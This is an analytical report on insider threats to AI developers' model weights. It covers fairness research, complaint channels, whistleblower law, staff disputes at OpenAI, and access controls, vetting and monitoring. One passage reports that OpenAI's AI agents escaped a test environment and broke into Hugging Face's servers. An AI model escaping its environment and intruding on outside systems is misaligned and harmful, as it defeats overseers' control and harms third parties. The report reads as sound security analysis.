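CERT's main evidence comes from *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016). The paper began with three publicly documented incidents in which disgruntled insiders did deliberate harm. Coders rated each insider from −2 to +2 on perceived organizational support, engagement with the job and connectedness with coworkers during the early, middle and late stages of the incident. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connectedness in one. The combined ratings fell over time.

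The result for support is close to circular because the researchers chose incidents whose perpetrators were disgruntled. In the other ratings, one insider seemed fairly engaged in the job while working against the employer, so a manager who watches for lost interest in work could miss someone like this.

The researchers then surveyed a network of people who run insider threat programs, with about 100 member organizations. In August 2016 they received 25 responses, of which 23 were usable, each from a different organization. The questionnaire combined an established 36-item measure of perceived support, a 20-item measure of organizational justice and a new list of computer-related thefts and sabotage. Respondents estimated how employees in general felt about the organization and how often each kind of misbehavior occurred there, rather than reporting their own feelings or misconduct.

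| Estimated attitude of staff | Slope for frequency of misbehavior | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived organizational support | −1.04 | −2.71 to −0.41 |
| Organizational justice | −0.35 | −0.78 to −0.12 |

A slope of −1.04 means that an organization scoring one point higher on support, on a five-point scale, tended to score about one point lower on misbehavior. Moore and colleagues call both results negative correlations and describe the one for justice as weaker, but slopes don't measure how closely two scores are related. If justice scores varied three times as widely as support scores, the slope for justice would be a third as steep even if both were equally correlated with misbehavior. The confidence intervals also overlap, so the survey gives little reason to think that general support matters more than fairness.

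A more serious problem is that the same person estimated both the attitudes and the misbehavior. Someone with a low opinion of their employer may assume both that its staff feel unsupported and that they often misbehave. Skarlicki and Folger avoided this problem in their factory study by having different workers supply the two sets of ratings. Many answers were also missing. Only 22% of respondents completed every question, and 65% skipped the one about plagiarizing a coworker. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates.

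Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they could not generalize from this sample or show that support causes better behavior. The later article is less careful, reporting that organizations whose workforce feels more supported "display lower levels of insider misbehavior", although nobody had asked employees whether they felt supported. Its advice may still be good, since most of the practices are cheap and help to retain staff. But as evidence on insider risk, the 23 questionnaires add very little to the much larger meta-analyses of fairness and misconduct.

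### A simulated company

*Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* (Moore, 2017) used a simulation to estimate how much happier staff might reduce insider risk. The simulated company has about 1,000 employees, of whom 55% are satisfied with it and 45% are not. The dissatisfied include a disgruntled group of about 150, and 0.2% of that group attack the company each year. This produces 0.3 incidents a year, or six in 20 years.

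Moore then halved the rate at which satisfied employees become dissatisfied and raised the rate of recovery by half. Incidents fell by half, which he noted is unsurprising in a simple linear model. The simulation assumes that only disgruntled people attack, so every incident depends on satisfaction. The 0.2% rate is also an assumption, and the size of the disgruntled group comes from a Gallup survey's count of "actively disengaged" workers, many of whom probably just dislike their jobs.

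In the model, the saving is $1.5 million a year, out of $6 million. Only a tenth of that saving comes from preventing attacks. Incidents fall from 0.3 to 0.15 a year, which saves $150,000 at Moore's assumed cost of $1 million each. The rest comes from fewer everyday acts of misconduct, at $500 each. For a developer that stood to lose $100 million from a stolen model, the same reduction in attacks would save $15 million a year and make up most of the total saving. But that figure depends on an attack rate that nobody has measured.

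### How people lose their jobs

The evidence on dismissal is better, and losing a job was the most common trigger in CERT's sabotage cases. For *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), Allan Lind, Jerald Greenberg and two colleagues interviewed 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off. About 1% of those who felt most fairly treated when they lost their jobs had brought a wrongful termination claim, compared with about 17% of those who felt least fairly treated. The amount people expected to win also affected whether they made a claim.

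Some of this difference may arise because people who sue come to remember their treatment as worse than it was. A lawsuit is also a lawful way to pursue a grievance, so people who sue may be less inclined than others to take revenge secretly. Still, the difference is large, and it is based on what people did rather than what they said they might do.

Experiments with imaginary dismissals don't rely on people's memories of real ones. Richter, König and colleagues ran two, with 344 people in total, and found that respectful treatment in the dismissal meeting consistently affected how people judged the employer. In similar experiments, people were angriest when a security guard escorted them out in front of others. Praise for their past work usually helped, but made things worse when a public escort followed.

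This creates a dilemma for a developer because it has good reason to end a dismissed engineer's access immediately. It can ease the dilemma by closing the accounts during the dismissal meeting, explaining why it does this with everyone it dismisses, and letting the person leave discreetly. People who stay on after receiving notice are a greater concern because they may keep their access for weeks. In a survey of 147 skilled employees in this position, how fair they thought the layoff process was influenced how helpful they remained more than any other factor. The survey did not measure theft or sabotage.

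### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of what people do when an organization disappoints them. They can leave (exit) or try to change things by complaining (voice). Managers can learn from exits that something is wrong, but often not what it is. Complaints are more informative, but making them takes effort and can be risky. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to complain, and managers take complaints more seriously when the person could leave. Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about quality may be the first to go, leaving the organization without its best critics.

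Employees with a grievance can leave or complain, but they can also steal, sabotage or leak. The case for complaint channels is that fewer people will turn to theft, sabotage or leaks if leaving and complaining work well. This matters especially for developers that pay in shares. An engineer with $5 million of unvested stock has a strong reason to stay even when furious, and will keep their access to the company's systems. These developers therefore have a greater need for complaint channels that work.

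A good complaint channel could lower the risk in several ways. It might correct the wrong and so remove the grievance. Even if the complaint fails, the employee may accept the outcome more readily after a fair hearing, as Thibaut and Walker's work on process control suggests. A channel also gives someone with a moral objection an alternative to the press. Employees can also use it to report other insiders. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of workplace fraud, tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

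Complaint channels can help against spies and thieves if colleagues use them to report suspicious behavior. Someone recruited by a foreign government has no complaint for the company to resolve, and Linwei Ding showed no sign of wanting a hearing before he copied Google's files. But a colleague who noticed something odd could have reported him. For this to work, employees have to trust the channel, including those who have no grievance.

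No study appears to have compared the theft of valuable secrets at companies with good and bad complaint channels. The closest evidence comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analyzed records of internal reporting systems at American public companies. Companies whose employees used the systems more had fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This suggests that a large number of complaints can be a good sign, but companies that encourage reports may also be better run in other ways.

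Complaint channels can also backfire. Psychologists call it the "frustration effect" when people become more resentful because they gave their views and nothing changed. An employer that invites complaints and ignores them may therefore cause more resentment than one that never invites them.

### Concerns, disclosures, leaks and theft

When a company loses control of information, the law treats the people responsible differently depending mostly on what they disclosed and to whom. The company may be tempted to treat them all as insider threats.

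| Act | Who receives the information | Usual legal position in California |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern internally | A manager, a hotline or the board | Protected if it concerns suspected lawbreaking or, for some AI staff, a catastrophic danger |
| Whistleblowing to the authorities | The state attorney general, a federal agency or another public body | Protected on similar conditions |
| Leaking | A journalist or the public | Mostly unprotected, though federal labor law lets most non-managers discuss pay and working conditions |
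| Theft of secrets | The thief, a rival, a foreign state or anyone online | A crime, and grounds for a civil suit |

Motive does not determine whether an act is whistleblowing or theft. Publishing model weights can be theft even if the engineer acts out of principle. An engineer who reports a real danger out of anger over a bonus can still be a whistleblower, so a company that dismisses a report because its author is disgruntled may ignore a correct warning.

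Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given people immunity from liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover posting the secret online. Whistleblowers will hardly ever need to copy a model's weights, since emails, test results and logs are usually better evidence of wrongdoing. A developer can therefore protect its weights strictly without getting in the way of legitimate reports.

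### What the law and company policies protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most specific protections for AI staff in the United States. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Contracts may not forbid such reports.

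Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report.

The main gap is that SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A storage administrator who discovers that anyone can copy the weights may not qualify, and contractors do not. California's older whistleblower law protects employees in general, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, and poor security is often legal. SB 53 also does not list journalists or independent evaluators as recipients of reports.

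The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if those lapses broke no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court.

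In October 2024, five months after the scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. It committed to a process for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously, and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

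*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter signed by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June 2024, asked companies to accept that staff may publish confidential information about risks if other channels have failed. It is hard to decide when a channel has failed, because employees may think so whenever the company hears them out and disagrees, while a company may never admit it. The letter also asked for access to an independent body that could receive confidential reports, which would narrow this dispute.

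### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI has had several public disputes with its staff over safety and security. The first concerned a promise the company made in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

OpenAI's promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 could mean a fifth of that power at all times, or a fixed total that the team could use gradually. Neither reading covered computing power secured later. If the company's computing power then quadrupled, 20% of the original amount would be 5% of the new total. A researcher who joined expecting a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would perceive a breach even if the company kept its promise as worded.

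The dispute seems to have been about more than wording. People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never come close to receiving 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month. He wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.

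If these accounts are right, the company broke an ideological promise as well as a practical one, because the computing power was a sign of its commitment to safety. Leike used voice and then exit, as Hirschman would have expected of someone with excellent alternatives. Nobody has accused him of taking anything, but OpenAI lost a leading researcher to a competitor.

### Warnings about security

Employees have also warned OpenAI about the kinds of weaknesses that insiders exploit. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that the warnings began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Staff took them to top managers and the board, and some came away believing that their leaders cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

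One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but AI agents can now search it easily. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain model weights. It also said it invests heavily in security, including protection against insiders.

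The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

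These stories probably make OpenAI's channels look worse than they are. Employees whose concerns the company dealt with have little reason to call a reporter, and a warning that came true is more newsworthy than one that didn't. Some of the warnings may also have eventually had an effect. In August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) adds that on November 2 OpenAI announced plans to bring in outside researchers.

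The employees in these accounts could reach the company's top leaders but got no visible response, such as a decision with reasons or a date for a fix. Some people familiar with the warnings then talked to journalists without permission. A complaint channel through which employees get answers could prevent some leaks of this kind, although many outsiders would say that these leaks benefited the public.

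### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had acted "outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

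The researchers replied on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they denied mishandling information and wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said the next day that the three had committed a serious breach of trust and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

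*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

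The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. He said he had sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. The company accused him of leaking a document to outside researchers, but he said he had removed the sensitive parts. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

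In the 2026 case, the researchers may have sincerely believed they had permission, and OpenAI may have had a real rule that they broke. A developer cannot let safety staff decide alone which secrets an outside group may see, because details of a security failure could help an attacker. But if a company invites an evaluator in and then dismisses employees over how they talked to it, other employees need to know exactly what was prohibited, which OpenAI did not explain in its public statement.

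This uncertainty can discourage reports even if every dismissal was justified. Suppose three people notice a weakness in the system that protects the weights. If each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 66%. If fear halves each person's chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 39%. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing anything sensitive by having an independent reviewer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion, and by giving staff written examples of what they may share with an evaluator.

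## Access controls, vetting and monitoring

Unlike complaint channels, which mainly help people who have a complaint, access controls apply equally to an engineer with a grudge, one who has taken a bribe and one whose family a foreign government has threatened. A company can therefore use them without knowing what its employees think of it. But controls can also make employees feel distrusted, and several studies suggest that people who feel distrusted behave worse.

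### What each safeguard does

The simplest safeguard is to let fewer people access the weights. This reduces the number of possible thieves and the number of people worth bribing or threatening. Most researchers can do their jobs without being able to copy the weights.

Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. If theft required two willing employees who decided independently, the chance that a given pair would both be willing would be 1 in 100 million. But an approver is far more likely to be careless than malicious. If approvers let through one improper request in ten, the rule cuts the risk by a factor of ten rather than 10,000. Colleagues may also share a grievance, and many of CERT's "ambitious leaders" recruited other insiders. The rule still protects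 honest employees, because outsiders have less reason to threaten someone who can't copy the weights alone.

Limits on outgoing data make theft slower. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at a billion bits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 million. If the security team has a 20% chance of noticing the copying on any given day, its chance of catching the thief before the copying finishes is about 4% at the faster speed and 98% at the slower one.

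Computers routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but they normally have to decrypt weights to use them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. The system releases the decryption key only after checking that the machine is running approved software. This guards against the people who administer the machines, including staff of a cloud company that owns them.

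*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for AI security. They placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. Neither was among the six priorities they thought most cost-effective, which included cheaper projects such as shared guidance and incident response plans.

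Logs record who used which system and when. They deter people who know about them, and they let a company work out afterward what an insider took. But a person or an automated system has to review them. Google had evidence of Linwei Ding's earlier copying for more than a year before examining it.

A company has to remove people's access promptly when they leave, since most of the saboteurs in CERT's first study no longer worked for the organization they attacked. It also has to remove old permissions promptly when people change jobs within the company. Permissions that expire automatically make this easier because nobody has to remember to cancel them.

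### Which safeguards developers have

Anthropic has published the most detail. In October 2024, it described non-binding plans to end permanent high-level access to weights, divide information into compartments, plant fake weights as bait for intruders and regularly sweep its offices for listening devices. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the measures the company had built by May 2025, when it released the first model under its ASL-3 standard. These measures were part of a set of more than 100 new controls.

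| Safeguard | Anthropic's measure | When Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights | August 2026 |
| Two-party authorization | Employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval; permission then expires | May 2025 |
| Limits on outgoing data | Preliminary caps on how fast data can leave | May 2025 |
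| Limits on outgoing data | Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default | August 2026 |
| Logging | Central logs, with automatic alerts for suspicious activity | May 2025 |
| Expiring access | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | February 2026 |

Anthropic introduced the hourly login to limit the use of stolen passwords, but it should also help shut out departing staff quickly. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use is not among the ten notable controls that Anthropic listed in its February 2026 risk report.

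The changes from August 2026 came out of a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure had been growing faster than its defenses, partly because its staff were running many autonomous AI agents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

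Requiring employees to request temporary access instead of giving them permanent access makes theft harder. It does not increase the number of employees the ASL-3 standard claims to stop, because the standard makes no such claim about anyone who can request temporary access.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the controls work. According to the blogger's summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic listed ten controls on weights but withheld its caveats about six of them and did not reveal which six. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the caveats are serious.

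The same summary describes an incident that these controls did not prevent, because they restrict access to the weight files, not use of the models. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use unreleased models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They did not access any weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

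Anthropic also monitors its staff's AI agents. In mid-August this monitoring did not yet cover some employees and some use of sensitive computers, but by the end of the month Anthropic had extended it to most internal use of agents based on its frontier models. The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models, but reviewing an agent's work can also reveal what the employee asked it to do. Employees may reasonably want to know who can read the records of their requests.

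OpenAI described its controls in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held research model weights, and the research network allowed outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. An internal service gave employees only the access they needed and set a time limit on access to sensitive resources. Anthropic reported similar measures a year later. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, describes another OpenAI policy, called "information tenting", which limits how many employees can see sensitive work and where they can discuss it.

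Google DeepMind has published targets rather than a list of controls for its models. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 envisaged first limiting access to raw weights, and later preventing most employees from accessing them alone. The February 2025 version used RAND's security levels instead. It recommended roughly SL2, which does not cover insiders, for models that could significantly help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

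Google probably has stronger defenses than its framework requires. Its public security documents describe Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that software has been reviewed before it runs in Google's data centers. Google built it partly to reduce insider risk, so that one engineer could not secretly run code that reads users' data. The same kind of check also helps against sabotage, which is hard to stop by limiting outgoing data.

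Developers also depend on the staff of other companies. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Anthropic's models on their cloud services. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but it can't supervise their employees as it does its own. Confidential computing would be particularly valuable here because it reduces the need to trust those employees.

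### Insider-risk teams and former intelligence officers

Developers have also hired people to look for insiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council that includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director.

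These examples don't show how many insider-risk staff the companies employ. The closest published figure is from May 2025, when Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the low end of the 5–10% it had expected to need. Most of them probably dealt with outside attackers.

Some developers have also tightened physical access to their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and separates public meeting rooms from private ones, according to Constantin. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building.

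Former intelligence officers know how foreign governments recruit people, which is useful against the threat that prosecutors described in two of the five known AI cases. They are less useful against grievance, and the agencies they come from do not have an especially good record. Joshua Schulte, for example, stole the CIA's hacking tools while working there. Former officers are also used to workplaces where people accept intrusive checks as a condition of the job, and researchers who joined from universities may not accept them.

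A team that monitors employees could be used against people who raise concerns, especially if the same managers run the complaint channel and decide whom to investigate. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, staff at any developer might wonder whether talking to an outside evaluator would bring them to such a team's attention. They would have less reason to worry if different managers handled complaints and investigations, and if an independent person had to approve any investigation of someone who had recently filed a complaint.

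The discovery of a recorder in OpenAI's conference room that autumn increased pressure for stricter controls. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said that AI companies needed tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. A court filing described by AsiaOne alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An employee with broad access used to have to know where to look, but an AI assistant can now search everything the employee is allowed to see, which makes unnecessary permissions more dangerous.

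Tighter access controls also slow people down. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company that adds a two-day wait for access to each dataset may lose more to delay than it gains in protection, and its staff will look for ways around the wait. The same wait for permission to copy a finished model's weights would affect hardly anyone.

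### The case for and against deeper vetting

Vetting is meant to stop dangerous people from getting access. It can be as simple as checking an applicant's identity and references, or as intrusive as an American security clearance, which involves investigating a person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. The government continues to check people who hold a clearance.

The best argument for more vetting is that some applicants lie about who they are. Constantin quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it expects to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". A careful identity check addresses this and gives honest applicants little to resent. Anthropic also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on staff after they are hired. Checks before hiring can't detect that pressure, but continuing contact with employees might, if they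 feel safe reporting it.

Gekker and colleagues call for developers and governments to jointly organize personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. Companies would need the government's help because they can't check an applicant's contacts against classified intelligence. Governments also grant security clearances for access to their own secrets, so extending clearances to people who handle a private company's weights would probably require a new program.

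Security clearances have a mixed record. Schulte had one, but very few clearance holders have been convicted of spying. That might mean the checks work, but spying could be just as rare among similar people without clearances. Nearly all the convicted spies apparently decided to spy only after they were hired, so even a perfect check of their intentions at the start would have missed them.

Developers could lose a great deal of talent if they required a security clearance for everyone near the weights, because clearances are almost entirely limited to American citizens. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied the top fifth of AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, judged by their papers at a leading conference. It found that 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from China have since become citizens, but the requirement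 would still exclude many of the people who build the models.

Supporters of closer scrutiny of foreign-born staff can argue that some governments coerce people by threatening their relatives, so family ties can matter even if an employee is entirely loyal. Ding's case involved China and Alfozan's alleged contacts were Saudi, but two cases can't show how much nationality raises the risk. Even if foreign-born employees were five times as likely as others to steal for a state, for example 5 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, a company that suspected all of them would be wrong about 9,995 in every 10,000.

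A developer that treats people as suspects because of where they were born risks creating a shared grievance among a large part of its research staff, and some may take what they know to a competitor abroad. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics, often over undisclosed ties to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities as the initiative was ending. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and a background check is much milder than a federal prosecution.

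Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that risk-based vetting would let American developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. One fair way to do this would be to base the depth of each check on what the job gives access to. American and Chinese storage administrators would then go through the same process, and researchers who only query models would go through a lighter one. Vetting would still include questions about pressure from abroad, but everyone in the same role would answer them.

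A vetting system could follow most of Leventhal's rules for fair procedures. Applicants would know what the company checks, could correct mistakes, and could appeal to someone other than the person who rejected them. But a company can't always reveal intelligence it received in confidence. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a company that avoided hiring people from certain countries could face lawsuits as well as resentment.

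### How controls can provoke misconduct

A laboratory experiment supports the idea that control can backfire. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld put students in pairs. One student, the agent, received 120 points and could give some of them to the other, the principal, who received double the number given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice open or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

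| Minimum the principal could require | Average given when the principal left the choice open | Average given when the principal required the minimum | Principals who required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 48% |

The two lower minimums reduced what agents gave, and the 5-point minimum cut it by about half. Selfish agents would have given nothing unless forced, so any minimum would have helped the principal. Many agents said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. The 20-point minimum was high enough to make up for the lost goodwill.

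Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found weaker results in *Hidden costs of control* (2012), which repeated the two lower-minimum versions four times with 476 students. Control again reduced some people's generosity, but usually not by enough to cancel out its benefits.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to model weights. A minor rule that is easy to ignore, such as a weekly form on which researchers list the files they opened, depends on the researchers' goodwill, which the rule itself may damage. A system that prevents one person from copying the weights still works if that person resents it. The resentment would do its damage elsewhere, perhaps by making the person less careful about security rules or less willing to report a colleague's odd behavior.

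In *Understanding the mindset of the abusive insider* (2011), Clay Posey, Rebecca Bennett and Tom Roberts studied how employees explain new security measures to themselves. They argued that measures meant to prevent computer abuse can increase it, particularly when employees conclude that the organization doesn't trust them.

Paul Lowry and colleagues, including those three researchers, developed the idea in a 2015 study, *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse*. "Reactive" computer abuse is misuse that people commit in response to a new policy. The study drew partly on reactance theory, which holds that people who lose a freedom try to get it back, sometimes by doing what the new rule forbids. In a survey of 553 working professionals, those who trusted their organization reported less reactive abuse. Adequate explanation of the policy was associated with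 greater trust.

Neither study could show that security rules caused the abuse. Employees described their own attitudes and behavior, and people who already misuse computers have more reason to object to new rules. A company may also tighten its rules because abuse is increasing.

In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. In an experiment with another 200 employees, they told half that they would be under electronic surveillance during a task. Those employees were more likely to cheat when they had the chance.

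Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that people who know they are being watched feel less responsible for their own behavior. Monitored participants were more likely to believe that responsibility for their behavior lay with whoever was in charge of the surveillance. If this is right, monitoring can weaken people's conscience without making them angry. The effect was smaller among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

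A meta-analysis of 70 samples by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) found a slight positive correlation (0.09) between electronic monitoring and counterproductive work behavior. Monitoring therefore accounts for less than 1% of the differences in misconduct. But *Cleaning House*, by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015), found that theft fell and sales rose at 392 restaurants after they adopted software for detecting theft by staff, mainly because the existing staff changed their behavior.

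The restaurant software checked for specific kinds of theft, while much of the monitoring in the other studies tracked people's work in general. Alerts about access to weights are more like the restaurant software. Reading every employee's messages for signs of a bad attitude would be closer to general monitoring, and would also produce many false alarms. None of this research measured the theft of valuable secrets, so it can't show that monitoring makes anyone more likely to steal a model.

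### Controls that employees are more likely to accept

People seem to react to what a control implies about them as much as to the restriction itself. In another version of Falk and Kosfeld's game, the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the 10-point minimum. Agents then gave significantly more than when the principal had chosen to impose the same minimum. They could no longer take it as a sign that the principal distrusted them.

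A developer can make controls seem fairer by attaching them to roles rather than individuals. If everyone who can request access to weights needs a second person's approval, an engineer has no reason to take the requirement personally. Applying the requirement to executives helps show that nobody is being singled out. It also closes a security gap, since executives can be bribed or threatened too. Anthropic's recommendation that controls bind even a company's chief executive makes sense for both fairness and security.

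Explanations should also help, as they seem to have done in Greenberg's factories. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when electronic monitoring was open and less invasive. Monitoring was associated with more stress whatever form it took, including when it was open.

A developer could tell employees which systems it logs, why, who can read the records, and what has to happen before anyone opens an investigation. It would have to keep the exact alert triggers secret. Most employees can probably accept this arrangement, provided the company doesn't also use the security logs to count their working hours.

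Even a role-based rule takes a privilege away from people who already have access, and in CERT's model of sabotage, such a loss triggers resentment. A developer can reduce this risk by changing everyone's access at once, giving reasons in advance and making sure the replacement tools work. Strict controls are easier to introduce while a company is small, because later hires will never have had the access and so have less to lose.

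When a developer has to restrict one employee's access because of something they did, the employee will probably take it as an accusation, however politely a manager explains it. The developer should remove all of the relevant access at once, which the CIA failed to do with Schulte, and then give the employee the reason and a way to appeal.

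## Fairness measures and access controls compared

A developer can make the theft of its weights less likely by letting fewer people reach them, by making people less inclined to steal them, or by making attempts more likely to fail. A rough formula puts these options on one scale:

yearly chance of loss ≈ *N* × *t* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of people who could take the weights without help, *t* is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The values below are illustrative.

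| Situation | *N* | *t* | *s* | Yearly chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Fairer treatment halves the chance of trying | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 50% | 0.5% |
| The company cuts access to 20 people | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Both | 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 50% | 0.05% |

The second row assumes a favorable case for fairness measures, in which they remove all visible dissatisfaction. If weight thieves resemble the intellectual-property thieves in CERT's files, this might prevent about 14% of thefts, which would leave the yearly chance of theft at 0.86%.

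Cutting access could also backfire by angering the people who keep it, for example if the company surrounds them with new checks. But the yearly chance would return to 1% only if each of the remaining 20 people became ten times more likely to try. If their colleagues also stopped reporting suspicious behavior, so that every attempt succeeded, a fivefold increase would be enough. Research on monitoring has found no increase close to either of these, although it measured much milder misconduct.

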